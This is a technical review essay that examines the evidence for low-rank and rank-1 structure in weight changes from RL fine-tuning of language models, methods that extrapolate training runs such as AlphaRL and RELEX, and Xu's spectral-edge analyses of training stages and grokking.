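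Cai and colleagues also tested other pieces one at a time. The strongest piece gave the highest accuracy, and weaker pieces gave lower accuracy, so the ranking by strength does partly reflect usefulness. But several of the next strongest pieces also produced substantial gains on their own.

The leading piece may not be the only rank-1 change that works well. LoRA fine-tunes a network with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices, whose product it adds to them. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA with GRPO and compared it with the leading piece of an ordinary run. The cosine similarity between the two was close to zero. For rank-1 matrices, this similarity is the product of two cosines, one for the angle between their output patterns and one for the angle between their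 input patterns. The mismatch was mostly in the input patterns. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rank-1 LoRA can match full reinforcement learning. If so, one direction is enough, but quite different directions can produce the gains.

### How little of the displacement the leading piece holds

The leading piece doesn't dominate ΔW numerically, although Cai and colleagues call their finding "Rank-1 Dominance". They report the piece's size as a fraction of ΔW's size, and squaring that fraction gives approximately the piece's share of ΔW's energy.

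| Training method | Average size of ΔW | Leading piece, share of size | Leading piece, share of energy | Relative accuracy of rank-1 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 100% |

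Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In distillation, those examples come from another model. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own answers and the other model grades them. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The accuracies are for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset.

Under DAPO, the leading piece holds about 4% of the energy, far more than the roughly 0.1% held by the strongest piece of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers. But the other 96% lies outside the leading piece, and Cai and colleagues have to multiply the piece by about five to build the rank-1 model. When they varied the multiplier, accuracy rose quickly and peaked with the piece at about 70% of the size of ΔW, compared with 19% in the DAPO model. Ye and colleagues likewise note that without enlargement the piece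 would be too small to have an effect. The leading piece is therefore dominant in what it can do when amplified, not in how far the weights moved along it.

Measurements on other runs also show that the energy is widely spread across directions. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) decomposed the displacements of two mathematical models and one coding model, and needed the strongest 70% to 80% of the directions to cover about 95% of the energy. Ye and colleagues describe the typical pattern of strengths as one large value, a rapid drop, and then a long, almost straight decline.

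The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues attribute the concentration under reinforcement learning partly to on-policy sampling, in which the model learns from its own answers, and partly to limits on how far its behaviour can shift. But by their own comparison, on-policy distillation has both features, and its rank-1 model kept only 56% of the accuracy.

In the table, a smaller ΔW always goes with a more accurate rank-1 model. Accuracy doesn't follow the leading piece's share, since ordinary distillation has a higher share than on-policy distillation but a less accurate rank-1 model. Size could matter because a network responds almost proportionally to a very small change in its weights, whereas enlarging one piece of a large change can move the weights to a point that training never reached. The supervised rank-1 model scores 2.5%, far below its base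 model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the enlarged piece must have damaged the model as well as leaving out what it had learned.

But size can't explain the whole contrast. Cai and colleagues also tried keeping the strongest 90% of the directions, which requires almost no enlargement. The supervised model still had less than half of its accuracy, so its weak directions evidently mattered. The reinforcement learning model kept full accuracy at every setting they tried.

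### What the remaining pieces contribute

Ye and colleagues tested whether the other 96% of the energy was noise that could be discarded during training. In their procedure, called periodic rank-1 substitution, they replaced the displacement accumulated so far with its leading piece every ten training steps and then continued training. They did this with a Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and with one of Meta's Llama models on grade-school mathematics.

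Ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher rewards on the training questions than the version with substitution, but its test accuracy was only marginally better. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded pieces mainly help the model fit its training questions, which they call "implicit reward overfitting". The substitutions could also lower the rewards, since each one changes the model abruptly and the model has ten steps to recover. Testing both models on training and test questions immediately after a substitution would help distinguish these explanations.

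The discarded pieces looked more useful outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues took five finished models, built a rank-1 version of each, and tested them on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and safety (SafetyBench). The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 |
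| DeepMath-Zero-7B | −7.2 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | −6.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | +3.0 | −2.6 | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | −3.2 | +6.3 | +6.5 | +20.9 |

Four of the models lost about three or four points on knowledge and safety. The Llama model gained on both, more on safety. Its training had included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the supervised rounds had caused forgetting, which the rank-1 version partly reversed. However, the Llama model did worse on instruction following, where Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math improved.

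Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker pieces maintain a model's general abilities, but the starting model already has those abilities without any of the pieces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point for Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scored 78.3% on SafetyBench. The fully trained model scored 77.4%, and the rank-1 model 73.2%. Removing the weaker pieces should have brought the model closer to its starting point, but its score moved further away. Something about the leading piece must be doing harm, and the most likely cause is the enlargement.

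The weaker pieces could still protect safety if they offset side effects of the leading one. Ye and colleagues' comparison can't separate this explanation from damage caused by enlarging the leading piece, because all their rank-1 models use the enlarged version. Adding the leading piece at its original size would test this. If safety stayed at 78%, the enlargement would be responsible for the loss. If safety still fell, the protective explanation would be much more plausible.

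Yang and colleagues provide separate evidence that the weaker part of ΔW affects behaviour. They built each new model from two checkpoints of the same run, combining the part of one checkpoint's displacement that held about 95% of its energy with the remaining part from the other, which wrote shorter answers. Over nine mathematics benchmarks, the two combined models were on average 2.1 and 1.8 points more accurate than the better of their two sources, and their answers were 5% and 13% shorter than that source's. The exchange should have made no difference if only the strongest directions mattered.

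### Predicting accuracy from the leading pattern

Cai and colleagues also claim that the leading piece changes almost linearly during training, so that its early movement predicts where it will end. Their acceleration method, AlphaRL, depends on this. For each weight matrix, they record the output pattern u1 and the model's accuracy at successive checkpoints. They then use partial least squares, a form of regression, to find the weighted sum of the numbers in u1 that varies most closely with accuracy, and fit a straight line between the two. On average, the line accounted for 91.4% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.914).

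This R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because each pattern contains thousands of numbers and a run has few checkpoints. Let X be a matrix with one row per checkpoint, holding the standardized pattern, and let y be the list of accuracies with its average subtracted. The regression weights the columns in proportion to Xᵀy, so its weighted sum at each checkpoint is proportional to XXᵀy. If the patterns were random numbers unrelated to accuracy, with d numbers per pattern and far fewer checkpoints, the rows of X would be almost perpendicular and XXᵀy would be close to d times y. The regression would then reproduce the accuracies from noise, with an R² of about 1 − T/d for T checkpoints, or 0.995 with 20 checkpoints and 4,000 numbers per pattern.

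Real patterns, though not random, also give a high R² because they drift in a consistent direction while accuracy rises. Cai and colleagues have some evidence that the differences in R² between matrices matter. When they added the leading pieces of only a third of the matrices, accuracy was higher if they chose matrices with a high R². However, these matrices tended to belong to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, so the type of layer might explain the result.

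Predicting beyond the fitted checkpoints is a better test. AlphaRL multiplies each u1 by the size of the enlarged piece, repeats the regression, and solves it backwards for the pattern that should give a relative accuracy of 100%. Taken literally, this method requires the fully trained model's accuracy, which someone stopping training early would have to guess. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 relative to full training for three runs starting from Qwen3-8B-Base.

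| Algorithm | After 10% of training | With AlphaRL | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 87% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| GRPO | 83% | 86% | 92% | 100% |
| RLOO | 73% | 77% | 93% | 97% |

Using the first 40% of the run, AlphaRL came within three points of its target. Using the first 10%, it missed by 6 to 23 points, and in two runs it improved on its starting checkpoint by only three or four points. Cai and colleagues report an average error of less than 5% in predicting the leading piece's later state, but the early predictions in this table have larger errors in accuracy. The regression also used accuracies from MATH-500, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test. Across all six benchmarks, the DAPO run averaged 46.3% after 40% of training, 53.3% with AlphaRL, and 53.4% after full training. The corresponding figures were 45.3%, 49.4% and 51.5% for GRPO, and 46.4%,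 48.5% and 50.8% for RLOO.

AlphaRL did less well when *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a competing method. Over the same 250 steps, AlphaRL averaged 21.6% on the 7-billion-weight model, while ordinary GRPO averaged 23.1%. AlphaRL was also behind GRPO on the 3-billion and 14-billion models, and ahead only on the smallest, by 0.8 points. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully than their own, but the result suggests that AlphaRL's advantage depends on the setup.

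### Extending a run along one fixed line

Wei and colleagues avoid fitting accuracy at all. Their method, RELEX, finds the leading trajectory direction v1 of each weight matrix over the early part of a run. It fits a line to the coefficient c_t at each step t by least squares, c_t ≈ at + b, and predicts the weights at a later step T as

W_T ≈ W_0 + (aT + b) v1

where W_0 is the matrix before RLVR. The method doesn't enlarge v1 to match the size of ΔW. When Wei and colleagues fitted the coefficients over a full run of 500 steps, R² was above 0.98 for most matrices, although a path with no learning in it can also have a smooth leading coefficient.

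They trained three Qwen models on MATH with GRPO for 500 steps, saving a checkpoint at every step, and predicted the final models from the first 15% or 20% of training. The table gives accuracy on MATH, including results for a simpler method that draws a line through the raw weights of two checkpoints, without an SVD.

| Model | Before RLVR | AlphaRL | Line through raw weights | RELEX | Full training | Training used by RELEX |
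|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.3% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% | 20% |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models and came within 1.1 points of it on the largest. When Wei and colleagues added five harder competition benchmarks, RELEX averaged 30.0%, 43.0% and 46.2% on the three models, against 28.4%, 42.3% and 47.1% for full training. These results support a useful shared direction more strongly than AlphaRL's regression does, because the models RELEX predicted were themselves tested on benchmarks.

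However, most of the learning happened early, so there was less left to predict after 15% of training than it might seem. RELEX's prediction for step 100, made from the first 75 steps, already had 84% of the eventual gain on the smallest model, 73% on the middle one and 67% on the largest. But the coefficient grew at a steady rate, and at step 100 the weights had moved only about a fifth of the way along v1. Movement along the strongest direction is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

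The closest matches also come from the most favorable window. Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and the 75-step window gave the best prediction of step 500 for both smaller models. Averaged over the four windows, the predictions were 70.9% and 84.6%, about a point below full training, which is still a good result for so little training.

A direction that works well for one stretch of training can make the model much worse if RELEX follows it for too long, and a longer window didn't always help. From 125 steps, the prediction for the 8-billion-weight model still scored 85.6% at step 1,000, but the 4-billion-weight model's fell to 50.9%. From 50 steps, the 8-billion-weight model's fell to 22.7%.

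Wei and colleagues tested their design on the smallest model with a 75-step window. At step 500, using one direction gave 71.6%, five gave 70.6%, ten gave 70.5%, and the raw weights gave 70.7%. They argue that the SVD removes noise that extrapolation would otherwise amplify. The differences fit this account, but they are only about one percentage point, so linear extrapolation contributes much more to the result than the choice of a single direction.

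The form of the curve mattered more. A cubic polynomial fitted the early coefficients but then diverged, giving an accuracy of 0.1% at step 500. A small neural network reached 72.1%, slightly better than the line, although it was behind at some intermediate steps. The experiment supports linear prediction as a default that takes little compute, but it doesn't establish that the true path is linear.

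### Whether the leading piece grows or bends

Chen and colleagues challenge the assumption of linearity. They fitted straight lines to the leading matrix pieces over the first ten checkpoints of several runs, then used those lines to predict the next five checkpoints. More than half of the parameters had an R² below zero, meaning that the predictions were worse than simply using the average of the actual values at those five checkpoints.

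Chen and colleagues' many negative R² values do not necessarily contradict Wei and colleagues' 0.98, because the measurements differ in two ways. Chen and colleagues predict a new leading piece at each checkpoint, whose patterns can rotate, while Wei and colleagues measure movement along one fixed direction. Wei and colleagues also calculate R² on the data used for the fit, while Chen and colleagues calculate it out of sample, which is a severe test over a short period. If the true values are 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 and every prediction is 1.5 too high, R² is −0.13, even though the slope is exactly right. The negative values therefore rule out accurate linear prediction of each number, but a linear prediction could still be good enough to improve a model.

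Chen and colleagues also tracked the leading piece's share during training. They divided σ1 by the sum of all the strengths, without squaring, so their values aren't energy shares as defined here. In ordinary full training, the ratio rose early. With LoRA, it reached higher values and kept rising in both Qwen and Llama models.

Some of the difference comes from LoRA itself. Chen and colleagues used a LoRA of rank 64, so ΔW had at most 64 pieces and the ratio could never fall below 1.6%. For a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the minimum is 0.02%. They also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA. The ratio's continued rise is more informative than its level, but the ratio could rise even if every step pushed equally hard along the same direction. Suppose that each step moves the weights by 1 along a fixed direction and adds random movement of size 10, spread over many other directions.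 The steady part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The steady direction's share of the energy is then 1% after one step, 20% after 25 steps and 50% after 100.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds a related pattern in models that reason about images. In their middle and later layers, the strengths of the directions fell off more steeply after reinforcement learning than in the comparison checkpoint. Concentration may therefore vary with depth, which an average over a whole model would hide.

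### Sparse changes, full rank and principal directions

Two other findings about reinforcement learning appear to conflict with the rank-1 results. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights hadn't changed. Yet in the four models whose ranks it reports, the displacement matrices had an average rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

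Neither rank nor sparsity measures how a matrix's energy is distributed. Rank counts even the weakest pieces, so a matrix can have full rank even if one piece holds 99% of its energy. Sparsity doesn't imply low rank, since a 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix is 99.9% zeros but has full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues rule out the literal claim that reinforcement learning moves each matrix in only a few directions, but they don't rule out Cai and colleagues' functional claim.

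Rounding complicates both measurements. Many models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring storable values are about 0.00006 apart, and a change of less than half that distance can disappear. Rounding acts on each entry separately, so even a displacement of exactly rank one would usually have a much higher rank after storage. Using a measure designed for this format, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They conclude that many weights were changing by amounts too small for the format to record.

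Zhu and colleagues' main finding is that RLVR avoids the "principal directions", by which they mean the strongest directions of the pretrained weights W_0, not those of ΔW. This is compatible with a rank-1 ΔW. Suppose W_0 has a strength of 10 along one pair of patterns and 1 along another, and training raises the second strength to 1.1. ΔW then has rank 1, but the principal direction of W_0 hasn't changed.

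Zhu and colleagues tested for avoidance by rebuilding each W_0 from its strongest pieces and marking the largest entries. Reinforcement learning changed those entries less often than expected by chance. It also rotated the strongest directions of the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning did. In a further experiment, they trained only some of the weights. Training only the principal half slowed learning and gave the worst results of the options they tried. Training about 70% of the weights, mostly those outside the principal half, came close to ordinary training.

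These results also make it unclear what the strongest directions of ΔW represent. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that began from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the positions of the changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, where 1 is complete agreement and chance would give about 0.44. When they rotated the weights in chosen layers without altering what the model computed, the overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. The pretrained weights therefore help determine which weights reinforcement learning changes. Overlapping positions don't prove that the strongest directions agree, but two runs could share part of ΔW because they started from the same model, whatever each one was learning.

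Evidence from robotics shows that the inputs can also make a displacement low-rank. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies models that control robots from images and written instructions. These models turn random noise into a sequence of movements over a few refinement steps, and small components called timestep modules receive only the current step number. After reinforcement learning, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of the energy in these modules' displacements, compared with 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation learning. Displacements in the attention and feed-forward layers stayed high-rank. Rebuilding the modules from only their four strongest directions preserved most of the performance, and removing those four destroyed much of it.

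The low rank, however, came from training on only a few fixed refinement steps, not from rewards. Reinforcement learning uses such fixed steps, while ordinary imitation learning draws its steps from a continuous range. When Oh and colleagues ran imitation learning with the same fixed steps, its displacements became low-rank too. This happens because the gradient is a sum of outer products, so a layer that only ever receives four different inputs has a gradient of rank at most four. The rank of the displacement can be somewhat higher, because the optimizer rescales the gradient and the layer's inputs shift as earlier layers train.

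## The view that gaps between directions mark stages of training

In a series of papers from 2026, Yongzhong Xu uses the relative strength of directions to divide a training run into stages, whereas researchers in the reinforcement learning studies use it to examine how much a single direction can accomplish. If a network is moving steadily along two directions, a decomposition of its recent updates should give two large strengths, then a drop to a series of small ones. Xu calls the place where the drop occurs the "spectral edge" and argues that changes in it accompany changes in what the network is learning.

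### Following a gap through training

The method takes a window of the W most recent updates, performs a trajectory decomposition on them, and divides each direction's strength by that of the next direction. The largest ratio marks the edge, and Xu calls the number of directions before it the signal rank. The window then moves forward by one update and the calculation repeats.

Suppose the strengths in a window of five updates are 20, 10, 4, 3.8 and 3.6. The ratios are 2.0, 2.5, 1.05 and 1.06, so the edge comes after the second direction and the signal rank is 2. The ratio σ2/σ3 would drop from 2.5 to 1.1 if the second strength later fell to 4.4 or if the third rose to 9. A plot of σ2/σ3 alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has almost stopped moving along one direction, as in the first case, or begun moving along another, as in the second.

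A mathematical reason to care about gaps comes from a theorem by Davis and Kahan, which Xu relies on. It limits how far the leading directions can rotate when the matrix changes. The sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between the eigenvalues (the squared strengths). The directions can turn by at most about 6 degrees if the gap is ten times the change, but there is no limit once the gap is no larger than the change. The theorem doesn't imply that the directions will turn when the gap is small, and it has no connection with the loss.

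In the language-model experiments, each "update" is the difference between two checkpoints 200 steps apart, so a window of ten updates covers 2,000 steps of training. Any movement that reverses between one checkpoint and the next cancels out before the decomposition. A run of 10,000 steps gives 50 updates and only 41 window positions, and neighbouring positions share nine of their ten updates.

### Two language models

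Xu first trained a transformer with 51 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using AdamW and four seeds. With a window of ten, σ2/σ3 peaked at 1.75 on average, and all four runs went through the same three stages.

| Stage | Approximate steps | σ2/σ3 | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1,000–5,000 | Climbs from 1.2 to its peak | Makes 70–80% of its total improvement |
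| Plateau | 5,000–7,000 | Stays near its peak | Improves slowly |
| Collapse | 7,000–9,000 | Falls below 1.2 | Levels off |

Xu interprets the two leading directions as a steady drift and an oscillation, and the collapse as the point where the second direction merges with the noise. The collapse came at step 7,500, give or take 300 steps, in all four runs. This agreement between seeds is the best evidence that the pattern is real, but it doesn't show that learning causes the pattern. The runs had the same settings, so anything tied to the step count would also recur at the same time.

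The second experiment followed GPT-2 from step 13,800 to step 25,600. At step 17,800, the training data changed from FineWeb to OpenWebText, two collections of web pages. The ratio σ3/σ4 changed sharply, and three statistical methods placed the change at step 18,000 or 18,200. However, the learning rate also switched from gradually falling to constant when the data changed, so it may have caused the change in the ratio instead of the data.

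The switch was easy to see without a decomposition, because the held-out loss fell from 3.291 to 3.162 between neighbouring checkpoints. Xu acknowledges that at this scale the gap offers no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly. The gap was also small, with σ3/σ4 averaging about 1.08 and peaking at about 1.13.

### Which gap to follow

Xu reports a signal rank of 2 for the TinyStories model and 3 for GPT-2, and suggests that the rank rises with the complexity of the task. But Xu got the 3 by calculating how closely each ratio followed the held-out loss and choosing the best, σ3/σ4, which had a correlation of 0.87. The largest-ratio rule gave GPT-2 a rank of 1 or 2, depending on the stage of training. σ2/σ3, the ratio that had mattered in the smaller model, had the weakest correlation reported for GPT-2, at 0.21.

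Xu later counted the results of the largest-ratio rule across all windows, and the same mismatch appeared in both models.

| Model | Most common rank by largest ratio | Windows with that rank | Rank by correlation with loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 51M | 1 | 56 of 72 | 2 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 2 | 21 of 41 | 3 |

Xu's explanation is that the largest gap is already settled, while the next one is an "active frontier" where directions rotate more easily and respond sooner to changes in training. This is consistent with the Davis–Kahan theorem. But Xu also argues in the same paper that transitions always occur at the largest ratio, never at secondary gaps, which contradicts the frontier explanation.

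Choosing a ratio by its correlation with the loss also weakens that correlation as evidence. With ten updates there are nine ratios, and Xu compares each with the loss at several time delays, so the best correlation will be high partly because it was picked from many. The runner-up, σ4/σ5, reached 0.86, so the correlation hardly singles out one boundary. A stronger test would choose the ratio on one run and measure its correlation on another.

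The rank also depends on the optimizer. For the same TinyStories model, Xu reports a rank of 2 with AdamW and 1 with Muon, so the number of strong directions can't depend on the task alone.

### Whether the gap leads or follows the loss

If a gap changes before the loss does, it could help predict changes in the loss. To test this, Xu removed the slow trend from both curves, shifted one against the other, and recorded the shift that gave the strongest correlation. The best shift depended on the window.

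| Model | Updates in window | Ratio | Strength of correlation | Which changes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 10 | σ2/σ3 | 0.74 | Loss, by 1 checkpoint |
| TinyStories | 15 | σ2/σ3 | 0.09 | Loss, by 2 |
| TinyStories | 20 | σ2/σ3 | 0.55 | Gap, by 1 |
| TinyStories | 25 | σ2/σ3 | 0.15 | Gap, by 4 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | σ3/σ4 | 0.87 | Loss, by 1 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | σ1/σ2 | 0.80 | Neither |
| GPT-2 | 30 | σ1/σ2 | 0.88 | Gap, by 2 |

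Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows taking in more of the run's history, but averaging over a longer past would normally delay a signal, not advance it. How the windows are dated may matter more. If a window's date is its midpoint, a window of 20 updates includes 2,000 steps of training after that date, which a real forecast could not use, and a longer window includes even more. Xu describes the TinyStories ratio as rising from about step 1,000, although the first window of ten updates doesn't end until step 2,000, so at least some dates seem to fall before the window's end.

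The correlations behind the reversal are also uneven. In the TinyStories rows, only the windows of 10 and 20 have a substantial correlation. The 0.74 figure comes from the seed with the strongest correlation, and the other three seeds gave 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 with the same window. A much simpler measure, the length of the average update in the window, followed the loss more closely than σ2/σ3 in two of the four seeds. For GPT-2, the ratio changes along with the window, so the rows don't all show the same quantity.

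Xu also used Granger tests, which check whether adding the past of one series improves predictions of another made from its own past. For GPT-2 with a window of ten, the loss predicted the gap, σ3/σ4, much better than the gap predicted the loss. With a window of 20, only the gap significantly predicted the loss (p = 0.002). With a window of 30, each significantly predicted the other, and the loss again had the smaller p-value as a predictor (0.003 against 0.032). The tests therefore don't support a simple rule that longer windows make the gap lead the loss.

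The gap kept some of its predictive value after Xu removed the part of σ3/σ4 that the current loss could explain (p = 0.018 with a window of ten). But such p-values are unreliable because the windows overlap and there are only about 50 checkpoints, and Xu advises caution about them.

Even the sign of the relationship between the gap and the loss changes during training. In GPT-2, the correlation between σ3/σ4 and the loss was about −0.95 late in pretraining, between 0.70 and 0.90 after the change of data, and between −0.53 and −0.78 once the model began to overfit. A rising gap can therefore accompany either a falling or a rising loss, so interpreting it requires already knowing the stage of training.

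### Why the usual noise threshold fails

Random-matrix theory can help separate signal from noise without using the loss. If every weight's update contains independent noise of the same size, ten rows of that noise, each with more than 100 million entries, are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long, so their ten strengths are nearly identical. A direction whose strength is clearly above that shared level must then contain something other than noise.

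Real updates don't fit this model. For TinyStories, the theory predicted that the eigenvalues in the noisy tail would vary by about 0.1% around their mean, but Xu measured 69% in one early window. Xu attributes the difference to Adam's rescaling of each weight's step. When noise differs greatly in size from weight to weight, it is concentrated in far fewer directions than there are weights. As a rough estimate, W rows of noise spread evenly over d directions give a variation of about √(W/d), so ten rows would give 69% if d were only about 20.

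Xu found that even the weakest of the ten strengths was between 8 and 63 times the standard threshold in both language models, and concluded that all ten directions are signal. The threshold therefore can't locate an edge. In the revised account, the edge separates strong signal from weaker signal, rather than learning from noise as in the original.

A direction above the threshold isn't necessarily signal, because the threshold assumes a kind of noise that the measurements ruled out. Noise can also produce a gap if its size changes during the window. For example, two perpendicular random updates with lengths of 2 and 1 involve no learning, but they produce directions with strengths of 2 and 1. That ratio is larger than any TinyStories average for σ2/σ3.

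### The claimed warnings of grokking

An early warning would be most useful for grokking, which can't be predicted from training accuracy. Xu refers to companion studies in which spectral signals came 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking. They cover modular arithmetic, Dyck (predicting how deeply brackets are nested) and SCAN (translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions). The 1,700-step figure comes from one arithmetic example in which the gap σ2/σ3 collapsed at step 1,400 and the network grokked at step 3,100. But most of the evidence for advance warning concerns a quantity other than the gap.

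That quantity is the commutator defect, which Xu (2026) measured for six arithmetic tasks in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. To calculate it, one takes a gradient step on one batch and then on another, repeats the two steps in the opposite order, and measures the distance between the results relative to the step sizes. The order matters only where the gradient changes with the weights, so the defect measures curvature. In the four tasks where the network grokked, the defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy rose. It also grew, by a factor of 30 to 50, in the two tasks where the network never grokked, so even this signal can't establish that grokking will follow.

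In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) found that the defect also rose before grokking in Dyck and SCAN. In a trajectory decomposition of displacements, the leading direction's share began to fall before grokking in Dyck, but in SCAN it was still rising as the network grokked. In the attention weights, the gap between the first two strengths opened after grokking in both tasks. Xu concludes that concentration in a few directions does not always precede grokking.

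The gap in the updates distinguished runs that grokked from runs that didn't. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) compared 36 arithmetic runs using the difference σ2² − σ3². This difference fell by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and comparably in only one of the 24 others. But 18 of those 24 had no weight decay, which these networks need to grok, so the comparison is largely between training with and without weight decay. The other six are fairer controls because they had weight decay but a task too hard to grok, and the one run with a comparable fall was among them. Xu also compared values from early training with values after grokking, so the result doesn't show whether the gap fell before grokking, or how long before.

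Another problem with using a difference instead of a ratio is that the difference depends on the overall size of the updates. If every update shrinks to a fifth of its size, σ2² − σ3² falls to a twenty-fifth, although the relative strengths haven't changed. The gap can even shrink when measured as a difference while growing when measured as a ratio. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) includes measurements of this in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 71. Between epochs 100 and 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the difference fell almost 120-fold, while the ratio of the squared strengths rose from 27 to 212.

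That study tracked the ratio with a window of 20 updates and looked for a rapid rise. It found one in all 15 runs that grokked and in none of 15 controls without weight decay. The rise came at about epoch 174, about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it confirmed grokking after the fact. The result also depended on the network's nonlinear function. These 15 grokking runs used x². When Xu replaced it with ReLU, the networks still grokked, but the method detected no rapid rise in any of 15 runs.

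Shorter windows made the detector worse. With windows of five updates, it gave false alarms in all three controls that Xu tested. With ten, it again gave three false alarms and detected only one of three runs that grokked. The earlier tests on Dyck and SCAN used windows of three and five updates. Those tests looked for a fall in the difference rather than a rise in the ratio, so the false alarms don't directly refute their results, but the tests are worth repeating with longer windows.

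Weight decay may explain why a gap keeps changing after a network has generalized. With AdamW, each update is exactly the sum of a part from the gradient and a part from weight decay. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) measured how much each part contributed to movement along the leading direction. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the energy in Dyck and 89% in SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5% in Dyck and 0.2% in SCAN, and weight decay supplied the rest.

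The strongest direction after grokking therefore mostly reflected the weights shrinking. When Xu removed weight decay from a Dyck network that had already grokked and continued training, its accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 98.2% when weight decay stayed on. High accuracy no longer depended on the process that had dominated the network's leading direction. The decomposition can help to reveal this real change of stage, but only because Xu separated the two parts of the update, since the strengths alone wouldn't show which part was responsible.

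Xu ran all of these tests, including the Dyck and SCAN experiments that Xu presents as a replication, so none of them is independent. They extend the method to new tasks and architectures but share many choices about checkpoints, windows and thresholds. Xu has published the code, and most of the networks are small enough that another group could check the results by training them on one computer.

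### Directions from updates and directions from gradients

Xu reported a more basic problem with the method in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (April 2026). Xu decomposed two sets of rows from the same arithmetic runs. One set contained AdamW's updates, as before, and the other contained gradients calculated at each checkpoint on a fixed batch of 512 examples.

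Xu compared the resulting directions using a measure of the network's features that didn't come from a decomposition. For each input, Xu calculated how the score of the correct answer would respond to a small change in each entry of the vector that represents the input. This list of slopes is called a centroid. Xu then moved the attention weights slightly along a direction and measured how much the centroids changed. The direction's score is the average squared change divided by the typical value for random directions, so a score of 9 means that the centroids moved about three times as far as they would for a random direction.

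| Task (modulo 97) | Peak score, directions from updates | Peak score, directions from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9.0 | 220 |
| a − b | 3.5 | 191 |
| a × b | 3.5 | 215 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 121 |

The update scores come from one seed, and the gradient scores are averages over three. Gradient scores varied a lot between seeds (multiplication scored 327, 101 and 217), but all were above 100. The contrast was starker when Xu trained one network on all four tasks together. The network learned all four, but the directions from its updates scored between 0.1 and 0.9, no better than random directions. Directions from each task's own gradients scored 20 to 45.

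AdamW's rule shows how an update can point away from the current gradient:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m_t / (√v_t + ε) − ηλθ_t

Here m_t is a running average of recent gradients, v_t is a running average of their squares for each weight, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay. Because of the averaging in m_t, called momentum, a gradient from ten steps earlier still counted 35% as much as the latest one in Xu's runs. Each update also covered at least 25 steps, so it combined gradients from many points along the path even before the decomposition.

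Adaptive scaling, the division by √v_t, removes much of the difference between large and small gradients. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and 99 others have steady gradients of 0.1. The first weight's direction holds 99% of the gradient's energy. After the division, all 100 weights move by about the same amount, so that direction holds only 1% of the update's energy.

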